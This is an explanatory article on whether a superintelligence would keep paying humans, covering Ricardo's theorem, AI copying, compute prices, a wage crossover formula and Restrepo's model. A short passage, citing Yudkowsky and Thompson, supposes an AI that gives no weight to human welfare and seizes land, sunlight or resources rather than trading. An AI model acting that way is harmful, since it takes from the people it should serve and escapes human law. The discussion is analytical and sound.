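# Whether a superintelligence would keep trading with humans

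## The question and the theorem of comparative advantage

Economists and writers on artificial intelligence disagree about whether people could still support themselves through trade once a superintelligence exists. A superintelligence here means an AI system that outperforms humans at every task, including physical tasks where it controls machines. Such a system could diagnose illness, draft contracts and, through robots, lay bricks faster and better than any person. The question is whether the system, or the company that owns it, would still pay people to do any of this work.

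The argument that a superintelligence would keep trading with humans goes back to the theorem of comparative advantage, a result about foreign trade that the English economist David Ricardo published in 1817. The economics blogger Noah Smith applied it to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepted that AI may come to beat humans at every conceivable task, but argued that most people could well still keep good jobs. The Harvard economist David Deming takes the same side in *Superintelligent AI Won't End Human Work. Here's the Math* (2026). Steve Newman, in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, called Smith's argument "bunk" because the model behind it makes simplifying assumptions that strong AI would break. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), argued that comparative advantage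 would not protect people from an AI with a better use for their land and sunlight.

Both camps accept the theorem as mathematics. Yudkowsky proves it before he criticises how people use it, and Deming repeats the economist Paul Samuelson's verdict that it is true but not trivial. They disagree about whether an economy with a superintelligence would meet the theorem's conditions.

### Being better at a task and being cheaper at it

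A party has an absolute advantage in a good if it can produce more of that good than another party with the same input. By definition, a superintelligence has an absolute advantage over people in everything, measured per hour of work. A party has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to produce each unit than the other party would. Smith gives the example of a man who is worse than everyone at everything but slightly less bad at drawing portraits, which makes portraits his comparative advantage.

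Comparative advantage depends on opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that someone gives up by using a resource in a particular way. For an AI, the resource is usually compute, meaning the capacity to run computations (measured in operations per second) and the hardware that supplies it. Each running copy of an AI system uses some compute, and an operator can start more copies wherever there is hardware and power.

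Smith illustrates the idea with a doctor's appointment. Suppose that one gigaflop of compute (a billion operations per second) produces $1,000 of value in an hour running an AI doctor and $2,000 running an AI electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. If the owner of the compute uses it for the appointment, he gains $1,000 but forgoes $2,000. If he keeps it on engineering and hires the human doctor, the two together produce $2,200. The human therefore gets the appointment, even though the AI doctor would produce five times as much value in that hour.

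Whether an AI can do a step of production is a separate question from whether it is cheaper to have an AI do it. A trial in which AI outperforms physicians would answer the first question but not the second, which depends on what else the compute could earn and how much compute there is. Smith's owner has one gigaflop, so he must choose between running the engineer and running the doctor. With a second gigaflop he could run both, and the argument about copying starts from that possibility.

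### The proof

Yudkowsky imagines two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that produce hotdogs and hotdog buns. Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Freedonia is more productive at making both.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to produce 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to produce 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Buns given up for each hotdog | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Hours for 30 of each, without trade | 26 | 50 |
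| Hours for 30 of each, with trade | 25 | 45 |

The third row shows which country has the comparative advantage in each good, and it follows from the first two. In Freedonia a hotdog takes 36 minutes and a bun takes 16, so the time spent on one hotdog could have produced 2.25 buns. In Sylvania a hotdog takes 60 minutes and a bun takes 40, so the same choice gives up 1.5 buns. Sylvania is slower at making hotdogs than Freedonia, but it gives up fewer buns for each one, so it has the comparative advantage in hotdogs and Freedonia has it in buns.

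Now suppose Freedonia sends Sylvania 30 buns in exchange for 15 hotdogs. Freedonia spends 8 hours making the extra buns and saves the 9 hours it would have spent on the 15 hotdogs. Sylvania spends 15 hours making the extra hotdogs and saves the 20 hours it would have spent on its own buns. Each country still ends up with 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, but Freedonia works one hour less and Sylvania works five hours less.

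The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Suppose Freedonia must give up *F* buns to make a hotdog and Sylvania must give up *S*, with *S* smaller than *F*, and the two countries trade at a price of *p* buns per hotdog. Freedonia gains by buying hotdogs instead of making them if *p* is below *F*, and Sylvania gains by selling them if *p* is above *S*. Any price between *S* and *F* therefore leaves both better off. In the example, that range is 1.5 to 2.25, and the countries trade at 2. The argument fails only if *S* and *F* are equal, because then no such price exists. Smith's statement that everyone always has a comparative advantage at something is thus slightly too strong, though it would be an odd coincidence if people and an AI had exactly the same opportunity costs across all tasks.

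The proof doesn't depend on how productive Freedonia is overall. If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at making both goods, a hotdog would still cost it 2.25 buns, so trade would still benefit both sides. This is why "but the AI will be vastly better" doesn't refute the theorem. Freedonia would gain much less, however. For the same 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, trade would save it 3.6 seconds instead of an hour, while Sylvania would still save five hours. Even if Sylvania accepted 1.5 buns per hotdog, the price at which it gains nothing, Freedonia would save only 14.4 seconds.

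The theorem also holds between individuals. In a footnote to the chapter on foreign trade in *The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo describes two men who can both make shoes and hats. One is better at both, by a fifth in hats and a third in shoes. Both men gain if the better one makes only shoes and the other makes only hats. This example is closer to trade between a person and an AI than an example with two countries is, except that an AI, unlike the shoemaker, can be copied.

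### What the theorem assumes

Ricardo was clear about the first assumption, that each side has a fixed amount of labour. In the main example of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, a certain quantity of cloth takes the labour of 100 men for a year in England and 90 in Portugal, and a certain quantity of wine takes 120 men in England and 80 in Portugal. If each country makes these quantities of both for itself, the total is 390 man-years. If England makes all the cloth and Portugal all the wine, the total falls to 360. But if the English workers moved to Portugal and became as productive as the Portuguese, it would fall to 340. Ricardo wrote that making both goods in Portugal would "undoubtedly be advantageous" to English capitalists and to consumers in both countries. He thought such moves were rare because owners fear for capital they can't watch over and most people dislike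 leaving home.

Comparative advantage determines who makes what when the better producer cannot simply expand. Smith agrees, and gives the example of a venture capitalist, Marc, who types faster than his secretary but still employs the secretary, because there is only one Marc and his time is worth more spent on deals. When Smith republished his essay in 2026, he stressed that his conclusion had always been conditional: the theorem protects human jobs if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people, such as a shortage of compute or legal restrictions on the energy and land that data centres may use. The argument from copying is an objection to this assumption of fixed labour, and Deming calls Tom Cunningham, an economist at the AI evaluation organisation METR, his "friendly adversary" on the point.

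The example also leaves out transaction costs, which are the costs of finding, instructing, waiting for, checking and paying a trading partner. Hotdogs and buns cross the border for free, and nobody in Freedonia spends time placing the order or counting the delivery. The argument that a human step drops out of a chain of AI work depends on these costs, because waiting for and checking a partner who is thousands of times slower may cost more than the trade is worth.

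The assumption of secure property is harder to see in the arithmetic because it concerns what trade is compared with. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) points out that "better off" in Ricardo's example means better off than a country would be on its own. Each party must therefore own itself and what it has, and be free to refuse the deal and be left alone. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still have reason to put Portuguese labour where it is relatively most productive, so cloth and wine might come from the same places as before. But whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on what the dictator wanted. Those who argue that a superintelligence would take rather than trade dispute the assumption that property would be secure.

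Finally, the theorem assumes that the parties go on existing whether or not they trade. Sylvania starts with 50 hours of labour, and the example leaves out what the Sylvanians need to eat. Yudkowsky considers this the weak point, because the arithmetic takes everyone's labour as given, when in fact it can be unprofitable to feed a horse enough hay to keep it alive. His argument about sunlight is an objection to this assumption, as is the wider argument that human pay may fall below the cost of living.

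Writers disagree about why comparative advantage did not protect horses. After motor vehicles arrived, owners sent large numbers of horses to slaughter, even though horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in something. Yudkowsky argues that the theorem allows this outcome, because a horse's work has to cover the cost of its upkeep. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* replies that the theorem never applied, since horses did not choose to trade with their owners and could not opt out. Smith argues that horses lost a competition for urban land and for the human effort that went into their care. These explanations are compatible, but the failures they describe can occur separately. A horse that legally owned itself might still not have earned enough to pay for its hay, and a worker whose labour would pay for his food many times over can still lose his land to someone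 stronger.

### Four questions about trade with a superintelligence

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. There are at least four:

1. Do gains from trade exist at all?
2. Do they exceed the transaction costs?
3. Does the human share of them cover subsistence, meaning the resources a person needs to stay alive, in money or in energy and land?
4. Would the stronger party trade for what it wants, or take it?

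Under its assumptions, the theorem answers yes to the first question. It does not answer the second, because it assumes that making a trade uses no time or other resources. The thousandfold Freedonia example shows that the two answers can differ. Trade produces gains, but an order that takes Freedonia twenty seconds to place uses up more than its largest possible share of them.

On the third question, several writers who accept the theorem think people have read too much into it. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* (2026) accepts that some human labour will keep some value, but argues that this implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* adds that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or wages above any given level. This seems right, because the proof fixes a range for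 the price of a hotdog in buns but includes no figure for what a Sylvanian needs to live.

Wages can fall without job losses even before AI overtakes people. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) simulates firms made up of specialists and coordinators, and adds reproducible AI while human abilities still exceed the AI's. In the deeper of its two markets, all fourteen humans stay employed, but the specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 and the coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30, because the added AI expands output and lowers the price of that output. The paper also gives a condition under which people remain worth hiring when AI dominates human specialists. Their wage must be low enough to reflect their productivity relative to the AI and the cost of compute, and high enough to cover their outside option, which is whatever they could get without the job. Comparative advantage alone does not guarantee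 that such a wage exists.

The fourth question is independent of the other three. Even if a wage would feed the worker and hiring him would be worth the trouble, a party that can seize what he owns may gain more by seizing it. How pressing this is depends on who buys the labour. Smith assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, and he lists an AI that demands ownership of its own means of production as a separate worry. In his scenario, the buyer of human labour is a company subject to human law. A person whose wage falls below subsistence might still live on dividends, or on taxes that a government collects from the owners of AI.

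Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, starts from the other case, an AI that trades on its own account. His AI gives no weight to human welfare and needs zinc that humans own, which it can buy or steal. Ricardo's arithmetic is the same whether or not the AI trades on its own account. But a model of wages that assumes enforceable contracts provides no evidence about what Thompson's AI would do, because people may be unable to enforce a contract against it.

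## What happens to trade when the AI can be copied

Even if contracts hold and nobody can simply take what people own, an employer can run another copy of the AI instead of hiring a person, so he won't pay the person more than the copy would cost for the same work. What people can earn therefore depends on the price of compute. Smith thinks compute may well stay scarce enough to keep people in good jobs, but his critics expect owners to keep making more of it until it is cheap.

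### Smith's case for well-paid human work

Smith starts from what he calls a producer-specific constraint, a limit that applies to AI but not to people. Every task an AI does takes some compute, which is finite at any given moment, while human brains and muscles need none. People do need energy, however, and Smith concedes that his argument could fail if AI bid energy away from them.

Because compute is finite, its owners keep it for its most valuable uses and leave other work to people. Smith's last step is to argue that this work will pay well, because if AI makes the economy grow by 10% or 20% a year, society will soon be enormously rich. He imagines output of $10 million per person, when customers would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. This step is the weakest, because a customer who can afford a $300 haircut still won't buy it if an AI barber charges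 $5. For people to be paid well, AI time has to stay expensive, in addition to customers being rich.

Readers told Smith that he had underestimated how cheap compute would become. He answered that no amount of compute could break the argument, because more AI means more output, more output means more spending, and more spending raises the value of whatever AI does best, so the opportunity cost of using it for anything else rises "without limit". He also cited a formal model, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, though its results are gloomier than his essay. As Smith describes it, human labour stays valuable as a complement to machines, meaning that each makes the other more productive, until machines take over the last task that only people could do. Human labour then becomes a poor substitute for machines, and wages drop suddenly, but not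 to zero. Smith takes this to mean that people never become obsolete.

### The objection from copying

A person takes about twenty years to raise and train, while an operator can start another copy of an AI in minutes if the hardware exists, and if it doesn't, someone can build it. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, a published email exchange from March 2024, Newman asked Smith why an owner who cared only about material wealth would ever stop building. Such an owner would put every surplus into chip factories, solar panels and mining robots. Hiring people frees the AI for better work, but their food, housing and electricity use resources that could have built more chip factories. A robot growing their food, for instance, could be clearing land for a factory instead.

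Newman accepted Smith's premise that the supply of compute is finite at any moment, since nobody can turn energy into compute overnight. They disagreed about whether this matters in the long run. Smith had offered Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as a hint that compute might stay hard to expand. Newman replied that the world would presumably keep building factories anyway, and would fall back on the previous generation if the newest became too expensive. Smith agreed. When Newman asked whether investment in more compute wouldn't override everything else in the long run, Smith answered, "I don't know; that depends on technological considerations."

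By the end, Smith and Newman agreed on most points. If a natural limit restricts how many AIs the world can efficiently build and run, comparative advantage applies and people should have plenty of work. A legal cap on data centres' energy use would have the same effect. Without either, governments could share out the wealth, and if they didn't, much of the population could end up in poverty. Smith added that this last outcome also requires AI to replace every human skill. Newman said he didn't expect any serious natural limit. Their remaining disagreement is mostly a factual one about how easily the world can add compute.

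### A worked example

Suppose an economy has two kinds of work, designing and inspecting. A person can produce 1 design or 4 inspections an hour, and a copy of the AI can produce 100 of either. The AI is 100 times better at designing but only 25 times better at inspecting, so the person's comparative advantage is in inspecting.

If the number of copies is fixed and all of them are busy, an hour of human work still has value to the AI side. When the person spends that hour doing 4 inspections, the AI side saves 0.04 copy-hours (a copy-hour is one copy running for an hour), which is enough for 4 more designs. It gains if it gives him fewer than 4 designs in return. He could have made 1 design in that hour, so both sides gain if he receives more than 1 design and fewer than 4.

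In this version of the example, owners can add copies and the price is in dollars. An employer needs 0.04 copy-hours to replace the inspections the person does in an hour. If a copy-hour costs $50, the replacement costs $2, so he will pay at most $2 for the human hour. If a copy-hour costs $2, he will pay at most 8 cents.

| Price of a copy-hour | Price of one design | Possible price of a human hour, in designs | Possible price of a human hour, in dollars |
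|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $20 | 1 to 4 | $20 to $80 |
| $50 | $0.50 | 1 to 4 | $0.50 to $2 |
| $2 | $0.02 | 1 to 4 | $0.02 to $0.08 |

The theorem holds at all three prices. When a copy-hour costs $2,000, the inspector can earn a good living at a job that the AI does 25 times better, which is the world Smith describes. When it costs $2, he still gains from trade and does the work he is relatively best at, but he earns at most 64 cents for an eight-hour day. His wage buys as many designs as before but far less food, unless food prices have fallen by the same proportion.

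About nine million copies running around the clock would do the work of a billion people. A billion people who each work 2,000 hours a year supply 2 trillion hours of labor. At 0.04 copy-hours per human hour, that work would take 80 billion copy-hours, and each copy can run for 8,760 hours a year.

### The crossover

Four quantities determine when such work stops paying. For each hour of human work, let *h* be the copy-hours of compute needed to replace it, *p* the price of a copy-hour, *s* the worker's subsistence cost and *t* the transaction cost of dealing with him.

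An employer who hires the worker avoids the cost of a copy, *hp*, but incurs the transaction cost, *t*. The most he will pay is therefore *hp* − *t*. A worker with no other income can't live on less than *s*. A wage that suits both exists only if *hp* − *t* is at least *s*, so trade ends when

*hp* < *s* + *t*.

This crossover comes when the price of a copy-hour falls to (*s* + *t*)/*h*. Suppose the inspector needs $8 a day to live and works eight hours, so *s* is $1. If *t* is 20 cents and *h* is 0.04, the crossover comes at $30 per copy-hour. At $50, an employer can pay him up to $1.80 an hour, which is enough to live on. At $2, replacing an hour of his work costs 8 cents, less than the 20 cents it costs to deal with him, so nobody would hire him even if he worked for nothing.

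Comparative advantage affects this condition through *h*. An hour of the person's designing replaces 0.01 copy-hours and an hour of his inspecting replaces 0.04, so he does best to inspect. That makes his time four times as valuable as it would be if he designed, which is the most that choosing between the jobs can do for him. But *h* falls as AI improves. If a copy could produce 1,000 designs or inspections an hour instead of 100, *h* would be 0.004 and the crossover would be at $300 per copy-hour. Trade could then end even if the price of compute didn't fall.

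Subsistence cost can change as well. AI might make food cheaper, or competition for land and energy might make it more expensive. People with dividends or a pension can afford to work for less than *s*, so they might keep working after others have had to stop.

Newman raises a further cost in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*. People would do worse work than the AI with the same materials. Few patients would choose a human surgeon if the AI surgeon had a higher success rate, and few firms would hire a human delivery driver if AI drove more safely. Suppose the human inspector in the example lets through one more faulty part a day than the AI would, at $10 each. That adds $1.25 to the cost of every hour he works and moves the crossover from $30 to about $61 per copy-hour, so he would be out of work at $50 too. Cheaper compute doesn't reduce this loss, because the loss depends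 on the value of the part.

Even a worker who stays on the right side of the crossover may have to change jobs, since his best job depends on what the AI is relatively good at. Smith himself worries about this. He imagines that AI takes over medicine and medical schools wither, and then ten years later people are needed as doctors again because compute has become too valuable to use for medicine.

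### What sets the price of compute

An owner deciding whether to hire a human compares the cost of the worker with the cost of having an AI copy do the job. The cost of using a copy is what its compute would earn in its best alternative use, or the cost of another unit of compute if the owner can get more. Suppose compute is scarce, and an hour of a copy's work earns $50 and costs $2 to produce. Another hour would bring in $48 of profit, so builders have reason to add more compute. The extra copies go to less valuable work, and the earnings from an hour of a copy's work fall until they roughly match its production cost.

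The two sides disagree mainly about this. Smith's calculation uses what compute earns, which can be very high. His critics expect those earnings to fall towards the cost of producing compute, which may be very low, though it can't fall below the cost of the energy and hardware. The economist Pascual Restrepo has built a full model of human pay for the case where compute can do every task.

In Smith's doctor example, if a second gigaflop costs $50 for the hour, the owner runs both the AI engineer and the AI doctor. The AI doctor's appointment brings in $1,000, which leaves $950 after paying for the gigaflop. A human doctor would bring in $200, even if she worked for free. Hiring her would be the better choice only if the second gigaflop cost more than $800.

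Smith's reply about rising demand doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the world has a million hours of work for AI worth $2,000 each, ten million worth $50 and a hundred million worth $2. With half a million copy-hours available, a copy-hour costs $2,000, because some of the most valuable work is still undone. With five million the price is $50, and with fifty million it is $2. A richer society will certainly think of more work worth $2,000, but if builders can add copy-hours for $2 each, they will add enough to do that work too, and the new demand will lead to more compute at the same price. The price could rise without limit only if demand grew faster than builders could add compute indefinitely, or if construction needed something that nobody can make more of.

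Smith is right about the narrower claim that comparative advantage still determines who should do what as long as compute costs anything, because compute then has an opportunity cost. But that opportunity cost may be $2 rather than $2,000.

Compute is scarce but its supply is growing fast, so there is some evidence for both sides. An overview from November 2026 in *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, describes chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand that continues to exceed supply. In the same list, Jason Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In October 2026 Epoch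 AI argued that the build-out could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. Firms seem to be responding to scarcity much as Newman expected, by buying more compute. It is not yet clear whether supply will catch up with demand.

### Who gets the gain

In the example, any wage between 1 and 4 designs an hour leaves both sides better off. Where the wage falls within that range depends on how many AI owners compete for the worker.

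Suppose the economy needs more inspections than people can supply, so copies do all the designing and some of the inspecting. A copy takes as long to do an inspection as to make a design, so the two must sell for the same price. If inspections sold for less, AI owners would switch their copies to designing and buy inspections from people, and their bids would push the price back up. A person can do 4 inspections in an hour, which earns enough to buy 4 designs, the top of the range. The person gets the whole gain from trade, and the AI owners are as well off as if their copies had done all the inspecting.

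Trade theorists get the same result when a small country trades with a large one that keeps making both goods. The large country's own costs set the prices, and the small country gets the gain from trade. Yudkowsky's Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns, so if many competing Freedonians did the trading, a hotdog would sell for 2.25 buns instead of 2, and Sylvania would get the whole gain.

The whole gain from trade may still be tiny. At $2 per copy-hour, the gain from an hour of human work is 3 designs, worth 6 cents. Any transaction cost comes out of the worker's pay. AI owners lose nothing if the trade stops, so they have no financial reason to object if someone proposes to do without people altogether.

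A single owner of all the AI could keep most of the gain. No rival could outbid him, so he could offer slightly more than 1 design an hour, and a worker whose only alternative was to make designs himself would accept. The owner would keep almost 3 designs from each hour, worth about $1.50 when a copy-hour costs $50. He couldn't push pay below subsistence for long, because he would run out of workers. If the inspector's subsistence costs $1 and the transaction costs 20 cents, the owner could keep at most 80 cents an hour. A monopolist pays people less than competing owners would, but he has more reason to keep hiring them.

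### How fast the price of AI work is falling

Nobody sells the labour of a superintelligence, so the closest evidence is the price of getting a given level of performance from current models. This price reflects both *h* and *p*, so it falls when engineers find ways to do a task with fewer computations and when each computation gets cheaper. The studies that track the lowest price for reaching a given score all find steep falls, but their estimates of the speed differ enormously.

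AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Epoch AI measured how quickly the price per token fell for models that reached given scores on six benchmarks (standardised tests for AI). The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score, and 40-fold a year for matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions. The data run from April 2023 to March 2025. The fastest falls came in the final year, and Epoch was unsure whether they would last.

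Price per token can mislead, because newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so an answer may cost more even when each token is cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the cost of running a whole benchmark, multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The software result rests on only 21 price points. Gundlach and colleagues think their figures are lower than Epoch's because they count tokens, leave out the earliest and perhaps unusual period, and include almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

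The averages cover very different rates. The cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of science scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues attribute roughly a threefold annual fall to better algorithms, which reduce *h*, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. They also found that the cost of running the most advanced models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because these models are bigger and reason for longer. So work that AI has just learned to do tends to start out expensive and soon become cheap. If that pattern continued, jobs would reach the crossover at different times, and the hardest might reach it last.

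*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline. It used the kind of quality-adjusted index that economists use for computer prices, covering models across the market instead of only the cheapest at each performance level. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Half of the change came in two months, February and September 2025, when the index first included new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. From January to July 2026, the price didn't fall at all. Market-wide coverage explains part of the gap with the other studies, but probably not all of it. The lowest price among models more capable than the January 2025 median also fell by only 37% a year, so the choice of period and performance level must matter too.

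Employers buy finished work, so the price per completed task is the more relevant measure. The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, included a result on this, but the November revision withdrew it. Of the three per-task series in the revision, two rise and one falls, but all three are uncertain enough that the true change could be in the opposite direction. The main problem is the token counts, which Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, measured once, in the summer of 2026, and which Zhu applied to all the earlier months. So Zhu's data don't establish whether the price per task rose or fell.

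Epoch's Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. By Zhu's account, they look for the cheapest way to reach that level across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Epoch AI publicised the figure in September 2026. Zhu's per-task data can't be used to test the estimate because they include only 14 of the 87 models behind it.

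The table applies each rate to the worked example, where the price of a copy-hour falls 25-fold, from $50 to $2.

| Estimate | Annual fall | Time from $50 to $2 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, per token for a given score | 9- to 900-fold | 6 to 18 months |
| Epoch AI, cost of a given performance | 13-fold | 15 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, cost of a given benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold | 17 to 24 months |
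| Zhu, per token across the market | 1.7-fold | about 6 years |
| Zhu, per completed task | not established | not established |

The estimates that count tokens and follow the cheapest model seem the most useful for the crossover, since an employer who wants to replace a worker will look for the cheapest AI that can do the job. These estimates put the fall in price at 5- to 13-fold a year, but they cover only two or three years and are based on test scores rather than performance in actual jobs.

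Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compares the cost of AI with the cost of people using METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. On tasks of that length, the most advanced models cost roughly 3% of what a person would, and the share hasn't risen as models have taken on longer tasks. People still have this work despite the difference in price because a model that fails half the time is a poor replacement for an employee. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. Many people still have jobs because they are better than AI at parts of them, but nobody would have that advantage over a superintelligence.

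## A model of human pay when compute can do every task

Smith and Newman disagreed about whether compute would stay scarce. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to pay if it stopped being scarce. He is an economist at Yale and has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. In his model, AI can do every kind of work and the amount of compute grows without limit. People still earn a wage, but it stops rising while the economy keeps growing, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

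### The assumptions

In the model, people and AI can both work on any task, and their contributions add up. One person does one unit of a task in a given time. The amount of compute AI needs to do the same varies by task. Restrepo writes this amount as α, and it is the task's replacement compute, *h* in the crossover formula. If AI can't do a task, α is infinite.

He then makes two assumptions about the future. The first is that α becomes finite for every task and settles above zero. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) this way, as knowing how to turn compute into any kind of work. This is a weaker condition than superintelligence, because AGI in this sense could be far too expensive to use for many tasks. The second assumption is that total compute, though finite at any moment, grows without bound. In the model, markets are competitive, so workers and owners of compute earn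 what one more unit of their labor or compute adds to output. Returns to scale are constant, so doubling every kind of work doubles output. Hiring a person involves no transaction costs, and nobody takes anything by force.

The assumption about α also covers physical and social work. For physical work, "compute" means the combination of computing and energy that runs machines. For social work, Restrepo argues that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and he doubts that many patients would insist on a human. Such a system might cost more than it is worth, but in that case α would be high, not infinite.

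### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work or its value does too. The value of work is what one more unit adds to output. Restrepo suggests food, energy, science and the upkeep of infrastructure as examples. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both the amount of that work and its value stay bounded. His examples include crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics. People would be sorry to have less of these things, but the economy could keep growing.

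His first result is that AI eventually does at least part of every bottleneck task. Compute keeps growing and its owners could spread it over every task, so output grows without limit. Suppose people alone kept doing one of the bottleneck tasks. The number of people is fixed, so the amount of this work is bounded, and by the definition of a bottleneck its value grows without limit. Using AI for the task costs α times the price of compute. Once α has settled, this cost doesn't rise, because compute is becoming more plentiful. The value of the work therefore eventually exceeds the cost of using AI, and owners move some compute to the task.

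Supplementary work may never reach that point. Suppose a song is always worth 3 units of electricity, and the compute needed to write one could produce 10 units instead. Owners of compute would leave songwriting to people, however much compute they had. A songwriter who finishes one song a day would earn 3 units a day. If songs were worth 12 units, AI would write them too, and competition from AI would hold the songwriter's pay at 10 units a day.

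### Why specialisation breaks down

This result is compatible with Ricardo's theorem, even though AI takes on tasks at which people are relatively better. The theorem doesn't require both sides to specialise, and a large enough country makes both goods, as the competing Freedonias do. Restrepo argues that if AI kept to the tasks at which it is relatively better, its part of the economy would grow along with compute while the human part stayed the same size, and an economy that needs both must expand both. In *We Wont Be Missed*, the slides for the chapter, Restrepo asks what good a world would be with plenty of bread and no wine.

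A small example shows when specialisation ends. Suppose that output is the square root of the product of desk work and site work. Each of 100 people can do one unit of either. AI needs 1 unit of compute for a unit of desk work and 10 for a unit of site work. Both kinds of work are bottlenecks. If site work stayed fixed, adding desk work would still raise output, but it would also raise the value of another unit of site work without limit.

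With no compute, half the people do each job, output is 50 and everyone earns 0.5. With 100 units of compute, AI does all the desk work and people do all the site work, where they have a comparative advantage. Output rises to 100. Under this formula, half of output goes to each kind of work, so the 100 people share 50 and still earn 0.5 each.

Between 100 and 1,000 units of compute, AI does only desk work and people do only site work. As the amount of desk work grows, site work becomes more valuable, and the wage rises from 0.5 to 1.58. Meanwhile the price of a unit of compute falls from 0.5 to 0.158, so the cost of doing a unit of site work with AI falls from 5 to 1.58, the same as the wage. Beyond 1,000 units, AI does site work too, and no employer will pay a person more than 1.58.

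| Units of compute | Who does the site work | Output | Wage | Cost of replacing one site worker | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | people | 100 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 50% |
| 1,000 | people | 316 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 50% |
| 9,000 | people and AI | 1,581 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 10% |
| 99,000 | people and AI | 15,811 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1% |

In the last row, people still have a comparative advantage in site work and all of them do it, but AI does 98% of that work. If AI did only desk work, output would be just 3,146.

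### What people earn and what they add

Up to 1,000 units of compute, output depends on compute multiplied by labour, and beyond that it depends on compute plus the compute that labour saves. Each of the 100 people saves 10 units, so output is then 0.158 × (compute + 1,000). Restrepo proves that this shift happens in general. Once AI does all the bottleneck work, each extra unit of compute adds a fixed amount, *A*, to output, and a person competing with AI earns *A* times the compute their work saves. They earn the most in the job where they save the most compute. People in supplementary jobs that AI doesn't do earn less than this, because AI would take over their work if they cost more, so they may have steady jobs but their pay won't keep rising.

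The inspector's pay had the same cap as the site workers' pay, but it fell to 8 cents an hour as compute got cheaper. The site workers' pay levels off because other goods get cheaper too. In Restrepo's model, compute can make everything, including food, so the price of compute can't keep falling relative to the price of food. Pay measured in goods therefore has a floor, provided that only compute and labour are scarce.

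Labour's share of income still shrinks, because the human part of the sum is fixed and the compute part grows. Restrepo ends by saying that today's economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed." In the example, if everyone quit when there were 100 units of compute, output would fall by 84%. At 99,000 units, it would fall by 1% and then grow as fast as before. Yet each person's work at 99,000 units still adds 1.58 to output, more than three times what a person earned before there was any AI.

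Pay can keep rising if AI also does scientific research. In Restrepo's extension of the model, better technology raises what every unit of compute and every production worker produces. If compute grows at rate *g*, technology grows at *g*/β, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and output grows at *g* + *g*/β. His equations imply that production workers' pay grows at *g*/β. With compute growing by 30% a year and β equal to 3, pay would grow by 10% a year and output by 40%, so labour's share of output would still go to zero.

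### How much compute people are worth

Once AI does all the bottleneck work, labour's share of income can't exceed humans' share of all compute. Restrepo estimates human compute by multiplying the number of people by the operations a brain performs per second, a figure researchers can estimate only very roughly. He puts that figure at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ in one passage and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ in another. He uses 10²¹ operations per second for all the world's computers, from an early 2023 estimate.

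That figure is out of date. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, and that about 16 million of these were running. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a similar total of 17.1 million. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision (8-bit) operations a second, so 20 million could perform about 4 × 10²², forty times Restrepo's figure. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity measured this way grew 2.6-fold in a year. The table compares the 2025 total with 8 billion human brains.

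| Operations per second in one brain | All human brains | Human compute relative to AI chips | Years for AI chips to catch up at 2.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 200 times | 5.5 |
| 10¹⁶ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 2,000 times | 8 |
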